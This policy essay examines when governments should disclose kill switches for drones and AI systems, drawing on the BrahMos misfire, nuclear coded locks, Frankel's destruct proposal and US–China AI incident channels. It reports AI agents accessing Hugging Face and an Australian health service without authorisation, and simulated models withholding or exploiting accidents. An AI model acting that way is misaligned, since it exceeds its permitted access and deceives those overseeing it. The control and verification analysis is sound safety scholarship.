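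The most practical objection is that a shutdown could disrupt hospitals, banks and other customers that depend on the model. The sponsors reply that the response would be graduated, and the bill directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. Mark Beall, whose AI Policy Network supports the bill, argues that good brakes let cars go faster and that developers who can stop their agents will win customers. He may be right about customers, but a hospital that relies on a model to read scans would still need another way to read them if the model were shut down.

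The bill would require the company to warn users only after an order arrives. It would be safer to require it to tell them beforehand which services could stop, how much notice they could expect and whether an earlier version would remain available. Users could then practice switching to a backup, and regulators could learn from those rehearsals which services would fail first.

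## When does disclosing a kill switch prevent misunderstanding, and when does it cause it?

Disclosing a kill switch can prevent misunderstanding if the switch works about as well as its owner claims and a rival believes the claim. If the owner exaggerates, disclosure can make an accident look like an attack. The rival may have only minutes to judge whether an autonomous system crossed its border or broke into its network on orders or because of a malfunction.

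Radar can show where a drone is going but not whether anyone intended it. An intrusion into a computer network is even harder to interpret, because the victim may not know whose system is behind it. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents a week before OpenAI recognised them as its own. AI may also make such cases more common, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that a higher volume of cyberattacks can increase the risk of miscalculation.

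If a state mistakes an attack for an accident, it loses time to defend itself. The opposite mistake may start a war. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. This record is reassuring but a limited guide to what will happen when autonomous weapons are common.

### A missile that nobody could stop

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed missile into Pakistan. It was very probably a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. It spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace before it crashed near Mian Channu, damaging property but injuring nobody. The missile appears to have had no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could abort the flight.

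Pakistani officials said India did not call them on the military hotline, and India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly. Pakistan's air force reportedly suspended all flights for nearly six hours and put frontline bases on high alert until 14 March. It did not fire back, Kimball reports in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*.

Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch* reports that Pakistan then asked India whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it had failed. The question was reasonable because India's nuclear-armed missiles do have one. Anyone who assumed the BrahMos had one too would have found the flight more suspicious than it was. India could have removed that suspicion by disclosing that this type of missile could not be stopped after launch. An enemy would have gained little from knowing this,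 since there was no mechanism to trigger or jam.

India changed its explanation from a technical malfunction to human error, and Pakistan never fully accepted it. In November 2022 a Pakistani spokesperson still questioned whether the launch had been an accident, according to The Express Tribune's *FO questions India’s conduct as N-power* (2022). A year after the launch, India had not shared the findings of its inquiry, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Pakistan reiterates its concern on India’s irresponsible firing of BrahMos supersonic missile* (2023). The ministry also named a different launch site from the one Indian officials had given. Pakistan had a political interest in prolonging the doubt, so its statements don't prove that its commanders ever believed the launch was deliberate, but India gave them little evidence to settle the question.

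### What a rival can infer when a system stops

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a known stop function could help. In an example with invented figures, a drone crosses a border, and the rival initially thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody ordered it to. The rival believes the owner's claim that it can stop a straying drone 95% of the time. The rival also expects that a drone on a deliberate mission would stop only 10% of the time, for example if its commander has second thoughts.

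The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 such incursions, of which 200 are deliberate and 800 accidental.

| What the rival sees | Deliberate | Accidental | Chance that it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone stops, and the switch works 95% of the time | 20 | 760 | 20 in 780, or about 3% |
| The drone continues, and the switch works 95% of the time | 180 | 40 | 180 in 220, or about 82% |
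| The drone stops, and the switch works 60% of the time | 20 | 480 | 20 in 500, or 4% |
| The drone continues, and the switch works 60% of the time | 180 | 320 | 180 in 500, or 36% |

If the owner's claim is true, the rival learns a lot by watching the drone. The chance of intent falls from 20% to about 3% if the drone stops, and rises to about 82% if it continues. But suppose the switch works only 60% of the time. The chance of intent when the drone continues is then 36%, but a rival that trusts the owner's claim still believes it is 82%. If that rival fires back whenever it thinks an attack is more likely than not, it would respond to 320 accidents as if they were attacks. Had the owner disclosed the 60% figure, the same rival would have held its fire and looked for other evidence, such as whether more drones were following.

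The exaggeration does almost no harm when the drone stops, because the rival then puts the chance of intent at 3% when it should be 4%. The harm comes when the stop fails, which is when the two governments most need to understand each other. In this example, any claimed success rate above 77.5% would lead the rival to think that a drone that continues is probably attacking. If the rival knew that the drone had no stop function, it would put the chance of intent at about 18% after the drone continued, close to the original 20%. Claiming that an unreliable switch is reliable can therefore be worse than having no switch and admitting it.

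An owner should hesitate to claim that a kill switch works 95% of the time, because supporting that figure with 95% confidence would take 59 successful trials in a row. A cautious government could give a range, or a lower figure that it is confident the switch exceeds.

The result also depends on how suspicious the rival was beforehand. In a crisis, it might start by assuming a 50% chance that the drone's action was deliberate. If the drone then continued, that estimate would rise to about 95% if the switch works 95% of the time, and still to 69% if it works 60% of the time. Honest disclosure offers less protection in a crisis, so governments have good reason to exchange this information before one begins.

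A stop is also weaker evidence against intent when an attacker could get what it wanted before stopping. A drone sent to time a neighbour's radar response may finish in a minute and turn back. If half of all deliberate missions ended that way, a stop would lower the chance of intent only to about 12%. The same problem affects network attacks. A program may finish copying files and become inactive, and the victim may be unable to tell whether the owner halted it or the attacker is waiting.

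The rival must also be able to recognise that a system has been stopped. If a halted drone hovers over a radar station until somebody recovers it, the people below may think it is spying on them. An owner that discloses a stop function should therefore explain what the system does after it stops, unless an enemy could use that information to capture the system.

### How AI models treated accidents in a simulated crisis

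In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated games. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as a warning signal, the software sometimes replaced it with a more severe one. The affected model was told that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the more severe action.

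Accidents occurred on 46 turns. The software prompted the affected models to consider telling their opponents, but none explicitly did. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and blamed them on the other side's character. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 concluded that its opponent had a consistent tendency to escalate.

Payne regards this as a well-known human error, in which people attribute others' behaviour to intentions and overlook circumstances. But some of the suspicion was justified. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident, so a model that assumed such an action was deliberate would usually have been right. An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, adds that the accidents could only make an action more severe, and that two of them ended the game before anyone could explain.

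The models also had no kill switch to disclose and no way to prove that an accident was genuine. The experiment is weak evidence about how governments would behave, though it is more relevant to any government that asks a language model for advice during a crisis. It does suggest that governments should not assume a rival will disclose a known malfunction.

### When states reveal a military capability

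Political scientists have studied a similar choice, whether to reveal secret weapons. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but tells nobody. Because the machine is secret, it cannot deter an attack, and a secret kill switch likewise cannot reassure a rival. But disclosure may teach the rival how to defeat the capability. According to *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2019), states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when a rival may struggle to counter it.

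Two American decisions from the 1980s illustrate the argument. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio messages. It had other ways to gather intelligence, and changing Soviet communications would have been slow and expensive. The United States reportedly kept quiet about Canopy Wing, an electronic warfare programme meant to disrupt Soviet military command, because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses the programme exploited fairly easily.

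The same two tests can guide decisions about disclosing a stop function. A drone's owner can reveal more about one way of stopping it if the drone has a second, independent one, or if a rival would need years to exploit the information. The drone's behaviour after losing contact should usually stay secret under the second test, because a rival could exploit it quickly and the owner might have to redesign the drone in response.

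A state can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. It could invite foreign officers to watch a kill switch halt a drone in flight without letting them examine the radio or software. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach for weapons, and adds that a system kept too secret may perform badly because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. That would be a serious problem for a stop function, which people may need without warning.

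But Green and Long also describe states using disclosure to deceive. The United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding it false details about how they worked. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* explains that states may also reveal a capability to provoke a rival into wasting money on defences against something it only partly understands. A rival that knows of these practices has good reason to distrust a demonstration of a kill switch.

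A government that exaggerates a weapon to deter an enemy may benefit for as long as nobody tests the claim. But if it exaggerates a stop function, its next accident will reveal the exaggeration, and it can't choose when that happens. It therefore has a selfish reason to describe stop functions accurately, at least if it expects accidents.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew exactly how it worked, as long as the key stayed secret. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes a translation in which the enemy should be able to steal the system "without causing trouble". The principle is practical because a user can change a stolen key quickly, while replacing a whole system may take years.

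An operator could publish the whole design of a drone's stop command and keep only a private key secret. The operator signs each command with the private key, and the drone checks the signature with a matching public key. The public key can't be used to sign commands, so an enemy that captures a drone still can't stop the others. Each command also carries a number that the drone accepts only once, so an enemy can't record a command and reuse it.

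The principle works less well for the physical parts of a stop function. An enemy doesn't need a key to jam a radio, cut a cable or destroy the building that sends the commands. Knowing the frequency, route or address helps the enemy, and the operator may not be able to change these quickly. Storing the same secret key on every drone in a fleet is another weakness, because an enemy who extracts it from one drone could stop them all.

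In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire offers a way to tell the cases apart by asking why computer experts favour openness while armed forces favour secrecy. His answer, as summarised in Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, is that secrecy helps little when an attacker can easily probe a system to learn how it works, and more when probing is difficult or impossible. A hacker can test a program on the internet thousands of times, but an army can't repeatedly try to stop a neighbour's drones in peacetime without somebody noticing, so secrecy about the drones' physical weaknesses is more useful. It becomes less useful once the army has captured or bought one of the drones to study in a laboratory.

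Planners of nuclear command and control, which includes coded locks on weapons called permissive action links, also faced this choice. According to a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Security through obscurity*, they thought reducing the chance of an accidental war was more important than keeping the possible benefits of secrecy.

### The case against disclosure

Announcing only that a kill switch exists would tell rivals little, because the Pentagon already publishes its general requirement that people be able to deactivate its AI weapons. Military officers may object that the announcement invites an enemy to attack the switch, but that is a weak reason to hide its existence. Secrets also leak. In the 1960s the United States concealed how well it could track Soviet submarines, until a spy ring told the Soviet Union. Recovering some of that ability then took years.

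The objection is much stronger when one command can halt a whole fleet. A rival that thought it could steal or imitate that command might be more willing to start a war, because it would expect to face fewer weapons. Giving each unit its own key would reduce the danger, but the owner would then need longer to stop the whole fleet after a shared fault. Until the owner makes such a change, it has a good reason not to reveal that a single command exists.

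A government may also fear losing the ability to blame an accident. Once it has told its neighbours that it can stop its drones, they will be less likely to believe that a drone which kept going had malfunctioned. A government that deliberately sends drones across borders and then denies it therefore has a reason not to disclose a kill switch. Its neighbours would benefit from the disclosure, but they don't decide what it discloses. This may be partly why states say so little. In Payne's simulation, some models tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that an opponent who thought them reckless might back down.

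An honest government can make the same complaint with more justification, because its stop function may fail during a genuine accident. It can protect itself by publishing a realistic failure rate and telling the neighbour immediately if a stop fails. In the illustrative example, admitting to a 60% success rate lowers the rival's estimate of intent from 82% to 36%. This is still above the original 20%, so some risk remains even with full honesty.

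The most damaging objection is that a rival will dismiss the disclosure as cheap talk, the game theory term for a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. A government planning a deliberate incursion could announce a reliable kill switch as easily as a careful government could, so the announcement alone gives a rival no reason to trust either. Green and Long expect a rival to disbelieve a bare claim about a secret capability. A Lawfare article on AI adds that lying is easier when a technology gives little evidence of how its owner plans to use it.

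An announcement that can't be checked can still be useful when both sides want to avoid the same outcome. Two governments that fear an accidental war have some reason to tell each other the truth about their stop functions. But a government that wants to pass off an attack as an accident doesn't share that interest, and its rival can't easily tell which kind of government it is facing. The objection therefore still applies to a plain announcement, and the disclosing state has to offer something that a dishonest one would find difficult or damaging to imitate, such as a claim that the rival can check.

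Admitting a weakness is one such cost. When India acknowledged the missile launch, it embarrassed its armed forces, which made the admission more believable than a boast would have been. Its later explanation, human error, deserves more caution. India had agreed in January 2022 to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that a technical fault would have hurt sales more than a careless crew would.

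## What did nuclear states tell their rivals about weapon locks?

In the early 1960s the United States let the Soviet Union know that it was putting physical controls on its nuclear weapons, but kept the codes and circuits secret. It was much less willing to share the technology with China and Pakistan decades later. It also decided against equipping its nuclear missiles to self-destruct after launch, because military planners feared that an enemy would learn the code.

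### A lock on the weapon

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. It blocks arming, so a crew that has the weapon but not the code cannot use it. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, explains that the lock separates possession of a weapon from permission to use it. Senior commanders keep the code elsewhere and release it only with an order to fire.

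The earliest locks accepted a single four-digit code. A thief who could try one of the 10,000 combinations every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later locks used longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong entries. Designers also had to stop a thief from bypassing the lock. Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist, quotes a weapons designer who wanted bypassing it to be "as complex as performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

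Bellovin says the locks are meant to stop enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops, among others, but that the original worry was America's own allies. The United States had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for NATO forces to use in wartime. An allied officer might have tried to fire one without American consent, and a Soviet advance into West Germany might have captured others. In May 1962 a memorandum gave President Kennedy several options for fitting locks to the weapons in Europe. By early June his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had a crash programme to install them, according to the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

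The armed forces resisted the locks for a long time because they feared losing their independence and having a faulty lock make a warhead useless in a crisis. But the locks let the United States spread its weapons across more sites in Europe, which made the weapons harder to destroy or capture in a single attack. The Navy resisted much longer than the other services. Frankel reports that in 1990 it still had thousands of nuclear weapons at sea without locks and relied on its crews to follow procedure.

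### What McNaughton said in Ann Arbor

On 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, general counsel of the Department of Defense, spoke at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He discussed restraints that the United States could adopt without negotiating. The Michigan Daily (1962), the University of Michigan's student newspaper, reported the speech the next day.

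McNaughton described two kinds of safeguard against an accidental or unauthorised nuclear launch, administrative rules ("you may not") and physical barriers ("you can not"). His administrative examples were the "two-man rule", which requires at least two responsible people to be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon, and the chain of authority that starts with the president. He also discussed how wars can start through misjudgement. If each side fears a surprise attack, each has a reason to strike first, and he argued that the solution was for at least one side to have time to think.

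The newspaper's report only partly supports later writers' view that the speech was a message to Moscow, meant to encourage the Soviet Union to install similar controls. The report mentions a physical safeguard, which fits the locks Wiesner was then having installed, but it doesn't mention coded locks or any appeal to the Soviet Union. The student reporter may well have left out a technical passage. Even so, a Soviet diplomat who read only the newspaper would have learned that the United States had physical controls on its weapons, but little about what they were.

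McNaughton disclosed two of the five things an operator can publish or withhold: the existence of the controls and something about who had authority over the weapons. He gave no codes and, as far as the newspaper shows, no mechanism or test results. The order to install the locks was secret, and Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* notes that the copy the government eventually released is sanitised.

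The Soviet Union did later put coded locks on its nuclear weapons. American influence may have contributed, but the locks are not good evidence of it, because Soviet leaders kept close political control over their armed forces and did not want an officer to start a war. They might have built locks even if McNaughton had never spoken. Still, the United States gave up very little by making the speech, so even a small chance of influencing Soviet practice would have justified it.

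### When the United States shared more than an idea

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines why the United States has helped some rivals secure their nuclear weapons but not others. It compares American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia after the Cold War, China in the 1990s and Pakistan around the turn of the century. In all four cases, the United States stood to gain from better controls on the rival's weapons, because one that was stolen or set off by accident could kill Americans.

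Ding argues that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is. A state can pass on a simple safeguard by describing it, and the other side's engineers can work out the rest. A complex safeguard also requires practical knowledge that is hard to write down, so engineers from both countries have to work together for a long time. That brings foreigners close to secret weapon designs, so governments tend to allow it only when scientists on the two sides already know and trust one another.

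The locks of 1962 were simple enough that a few sentences could convey the principle to the Soviets. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia went much further. The directors of their weapons laboratories visited each other in 1992, and scientists from both countries later worked together on guarding nuclear material and warhead safety.

American and Chinese laboratories also began working together in the 1990s, on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, but the relationship was newer and narrower. The Clinton administration decided against sharing lock technology with China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. The exchanges collapsed after a 1999 congressional report accused China of stealing American warhead designs. According to Ding, the scientists had not had time to build the trust they needed to share a complex system.

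Accounts of what happened with Pakistan differ. In November 2007 the New York Times reported that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan guard its arsenal. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and training. American officials had also debated offering coded locks, but some objected that this would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. Pakistan, in turn, feared that American locks would contain a hidden kill switch. Pakistani officials say that their country developed its own codes, but outsiders cannot check how good the codes are or whether American advice helped.

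The law was also an obstacle. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers make or acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan is not one of the five, and lawyers could argue that a better lock would help it deploy its weapons. This reason for refusal did not apply to China, which is one of the five.

Ding's explanation is plausible, but four cases are too few to distinguish it from simpler ones. Russia already knew how to build advanced warheads, so American scientists risked giving away fewer secrets by working there than in Pakistan. Relations with Russia were also unusually good in the 1990s, while suspicion of Chinese spying was growing. And the locks changed between 1962 and the 1990s, from an added switch to something built into the weapon's design, which makes it hard to compare the Soviet case with the later ones.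 The safest conclusion is that a government can describe a safeguard to almost any rival, but needs much better relations before it can help install one.

Pakistan's suspicion also shows a limit unrelated to American secrecy, because any buyer of imported equipment faces the same doubt. A country that builds its own lock from a published principle avoids that doubt.

### Frankel's proposal to destroy missiles in flight

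A permissive action link cannot stop a missile once it has been launched. In *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (1988), Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the United States and the Soviet Union should be able to destroy their own missiles after an accidental or unauthorised launch. He called a device for doing this a destructive action link.

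Frankel pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed, in September 1971, to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. The country that owned the weapon also had to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". Nearly two decades later, the United States still had no way to do this to a missile in flight. Frankel searched archives and asked former senior officials but found no sign that the government had ever studied one.

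The basic equipment was familiar. Officers who supervise missile tests can already blow up a missile that strays, and Frankel reports that one came within seconds of destroying a Trident II during a test. A system for armed missiles would have to carry out five steps:

1. detect that a missile has been launched;
2. pass the information to a control centre;
3. decide whether to abort;
4. send the destruct code to the missile, usually by satellite;
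5. tell the threatened country what is happening.

Frankel calculated that a satellite in high orbit would need a transmitter of no more than 12 watts, about the power of a household LED bulb. The main costs would be launching the satellites and fitting a receiver to each re-entry vehicle, the part of the missile that carries the warhead back into the atmosphere. Under his proposal, only people entitled to order a launch may decide that a launch was unauthorised, so a president who delegates the power to launch must also delegate the power to destroy.

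The hardest design choice was how to destroy the missile. Frankel saw that the rival had to be able to confirm for itself that the missile had been stopped. The cheapest method would be a signal that disarms the warhead, but the threatened country would still see a missile coming and might fire back. A conventional explosion would show up on radar, but an attacker could stage one that left the warhead intact. Frankel therefore considered setting off the warhead itself in space, at very low power, because the other side could detect the X-rays by satellite and know that the weapon was gone.

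### The fear that an enemy would learn the code

The armed forces' main objection was that an enemy could use the device to disarm the United States. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran America's land-based nuclear missiles, refused to put destruct mechanisms on them because it worried that the Soviet Union would find a way to blow them all up in flight. The same page quotes General Power, a former head of the command, who warned that the mere existence of such a mechanism would give enemy agents a chance to "dud" the weapon.

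Frankel answered this fear by going through the ways an enemy might get the code, starting with guessing. He proposed a code of 32 binary digits, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer could broadcast all of them quickly, so the missile would accept only a limited number of attempts. With 100 attempts allowed, an enemy's chance of success would be about 1 in 43 million.

An enemy might also intercept the code when the operators change it. Frankel proposed combining each new code with a secret random key of the same length before sending it. In his example, the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The sender compares them digit by digit and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ, which gives 010011. The receiver, who has the same key, repeats the comparison to recover 011010. An eavesdropper who sees only 010011 can't work out the code, because any six-digit code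 could have produced it with some key. The method is secure only if nobody else has the key and the operators never reuse it, so the keys need as much protection as the codes.

Spies were harder to deal with. Frankel suggested storing the codes in separate groups, so that a spy at one missile field could threaten only the missiles there. He also suggested splitting each code among several centres. For example, if any two of three centres could together rebuild a code, a spy in one centre could not use it, and losing one centre would not prevent an abort.

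Frankel accepted that none of this would reduce the risk to zero. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, told him, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel therefore added a second code that permanently switches off the missile's destruct mechanism. Commanders would send it after an irrevocable decision to attack, making a stolen destruct code useless.

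This is a good answer for a deliberate attack, provided the disable code arrives before the enemy sends the stolen destruct code. It is weaker for a launch on warning, in which a country fires because its sensors indicate an incoming attack. Frankel thought his system would be especially useful there, because leaders would have about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was false. But they would have to leave the destruct mechanism on for those 20 minutes, which would expose their missiles to a stolen code. No arrangement of codes can remove this conflict, because as long as the owner can destroy a missile in flight, so can anyone who has stolen the owner's code.

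Frankel also considered whether a president who could call missiles back might be more willing to launch them. He replied that forty years of nuclear history gave little reason to think leaders would do this. That history is poor evidence, because no leader in those years had a missile that could be called back. A rival that saw the launch would also have to decide whether to wait for the explosion in space or fire its own missiles.

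Retired submarine commanders raised the more practical objection that the destruct mechanism would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. They still preferred it to a lock, because it would act only after a captain had fired, while a lock could prevent him from firing at all.

The idea persisted after the Cold War. Cole (2001) reports that Sam Nunn, a former US senator, proposed putting self-destruct devices on the nuclear missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries. He argued that this would protect against unauthorised launches more cheaply and effectively than missile defence.

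### How far the precedent applies to AI and robots

The United States accepted locks but resisted a destruct signal largely because a thief could use a stolen destruct code against the owner from thousands of kilometres away, whereas a stolen lock code is useless to someone who can't reach the weapon. A kill switch for a military drone or an AI system is much closer to Frankel's device than to a lock, because it stops a system already in use. Strategic Air Command's refusal is therefore the closer precedent, and it is discouraging. The success of permissive action links is weak evidence that armed forces will accept remote stops on autonomous weapons, or talk about them as freely as McNaughton talked about physical safeguards.

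The United States had about 20,000 nuclear weapons when it began to install locks, but officials could still count them and fit a device to each. Robots can also be counted, but software can't, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. A government could truthfully tell a rival that every model on its own servers had a tested stop function, but that assurance wouldn't cover stolen copies.

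The precedent is strongest on what a state can safely disclose. McNaughton could explain the difference between "you may not" and "you can not" without revealing any part of a code. Frankel outlined a destruct system in a public journal, including the transmitter's power. The system's owner would still have kept secret the codes and other details an enemy would need, such as the signal's frequency, format and timing. Frankel also suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union put their equipment on the same satellites, each in a separate package that held its own classified circuits. The owner of a drone fleet or an AI model could likewise explain the principle of its stop function and keep such details secret.

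## What could rivals verify without learning how to defeat the switch?

Few stop functions would leave evidence as clear as the X-rays from a warhead that Frankel's system had destroyed in space. If foreign officers watch a drone halt on command, they learn only that this drone stopped that day. The owner may not have fitted the switch to any other drone. Even with a working switch, a commander may decide not to recall a straying weapon.

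Without seeing a code or a radio frequency, a rival can still confirm that systems it picked at random stop at a moment it chose, and that the owner has not rewritten the stop procedure since a known date. It can't confirm that the owner has declared every system, which is a bigger problem for easily copied software than for drones. The table compares six arrangements, roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

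| Arrangement | What a rival can conclude | What the owner gives away | How the owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public declaration | The owner has staked its reputation on a claim | Only the claim | Make a false or vague claim |
| Incident notification | The owner admits that a system has misbehaved | The fault, and perhaps the system's abilities | Report late, or call an attack an accident |
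| Witnessed demonstration | The chosen systems stopped when told to | Stopping time, behaviour, and any signals the observers record | Leave systems without a switch off the list |
| Audit by a trusted third party | Records and sampled systems match the claim | Details to the auditor, a verdict to the rival | Hide records, or influence the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff act on real alarms as they promised | Daily operations, to the evaluators | Move awkward work out of their sight |
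| Licensed hardware | Covered chips stop without a valid licence | The number of chips, and perhaps their location | Use chips that lack the lock |

### Declarations

In a public declaration, a government simply announces that its weapons can be stopped. Nobody checks the claim, as with the Political Declaration of 2023. But a single accident can disprove a specific claim, such as "Our armed drones obey a recall order after launch," so it is worth more than a general one, such as "Humans remain in control."

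Presidents Trump and Xi made the vaguer kind of promise when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also still have to decide what counts as a major action.

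Even a strict version of this promise might not require a kill switch. A human could approve an attack by a weapon that nobody can recall, and both governments could still say a human was involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless states define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The power to stop an attack is a good candidate to stay in human hands.

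### The US–China incident channel

Notification goes further than a declaration because it concerns a particular event. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a notification channel. When their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talk of an emergency channel revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

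In September, China and the United States discussed AI within their trade consultations for the first time, at talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington soon afterwards, and their governments used nearly identical terms to announce a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for SI incidents. China's State Council called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", put the next exchange "in November 2026", and described a channel for AI incidents.

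The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term SI (super intelligence), according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry was more guarded, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in names is harmless unless it leads to a dispute about scope. For example, an official who wanted to avoid reporting a fault in a drone's fairly simple software could argue that the software was not super intelligence.

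Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list those subjects. The September wording covers incidents in general and does not mention stop functions.

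It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but there is no public confirmation that officials met that day. Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in Shenzhen, and China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on it, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. But that conversation may not have been the exchange promised in the September texts.

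### What an alert would have to contain

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff. Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

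Public statements had not settled any of this by mid-November. EconoTimes found no description of who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what either side must do after an alert. Detection, the first step, is also a weak point. The US government could not have warned anyone that OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face on 12 July, because OpenAI did not realise it until 20 July.

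A June 2026 incident shows what such an alert might involve. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached records about individual patients. Australia, as an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but a Chinese ministry might well have suspected one. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought it unclear how the American or Chinese government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

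The sender could make part of its message checkable by announcing a stop in advance. It might tell the victim that its agents will stop at 14:00, and the victim's engineers would see whether the traffic ended then. This would prove that the sender controls the agents, but not that the intrusion was an accident, since an attacker can also halt its own program on schedule. Even if the victim remained unsure about the motive, it could use the information to plan for the next few hours.

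Sending an alert has a disadvantage for an honest sender too, because the victim may learn of an intrusion it had missed, and so of a technique that works against its defences. Triolo said that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A sensible alert would give the affected addresses, the time of the stop order and whether the system obeyed it, but the sender would withhold how the agents got in until the victim had secured its systems.

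### A demonstration in front of foreign observers

Suppose a government invites foreign officers to watch it stop a drone. The officers should choose both the drone and the time, because otherwise the host could present a drone rigged with a hidden timer. The host gives them the serial numbers of every drone in a unit, and they pick some at random. Once a drone is in the air, they draw a random minute within the next hour and ask the host to stop it then. A timer would have a 1 in 60 chance of matching that minute, and a 1 in 216,000 chance of doing so in three tests in a row.

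The host sends the command from a closed room. Outside, the officers time the halt and check that the drone reaches the promised safe state, for example by landing in a marked field. By the usual sample-size arithmetic, if 29 randomly chosen drones all stop, that would be good evidence that fewer than one in ten on the list lacks a working switch. The officers can't pick a drone that the host left off the list, so they would also want an independent count of the fleet, for example from satellite pictures of the airfield.

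Rival officers watching a demonstration may bring radio receivers, and a recording of the stop command could help them jam it later. The host could run the demonstration on a frequency it would not use in war, but the officers would then not see the wartime radio link tested. Signed, single-use commands would make a recording useless for sending a false stop, but they would not prevent jamming, so a host that fears jamming may have to accept a less realistic test.

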